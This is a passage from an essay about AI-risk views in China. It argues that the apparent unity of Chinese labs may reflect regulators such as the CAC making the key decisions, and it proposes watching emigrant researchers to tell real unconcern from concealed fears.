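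Chinese labs would also seem less divided if the important decisions were made outside them. A researcher who expects the CAC to set the rules has no reason to lobby a manager who can't change them. The conflict between catastrophe prevention and growth would then take place between ministries and institutes, where foreign visitors rarely hear it. China Chatbot describes one such split, between the CAC, which enforces the Party's values, and the economic agencies that want AI to grow.

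Researchers who have moved abroad could help to separate these explanations. If Chinese engineers at Meta or Google began to voice fears about AI that they had never mentioned in Beijing, they had probably been keeping those fears to themselves. If they still seemed unconcerned, they probably hadn't been hiding much. But people who emigrate may differ from those who stay, and some may keep quiet for the sake of relatives at home.
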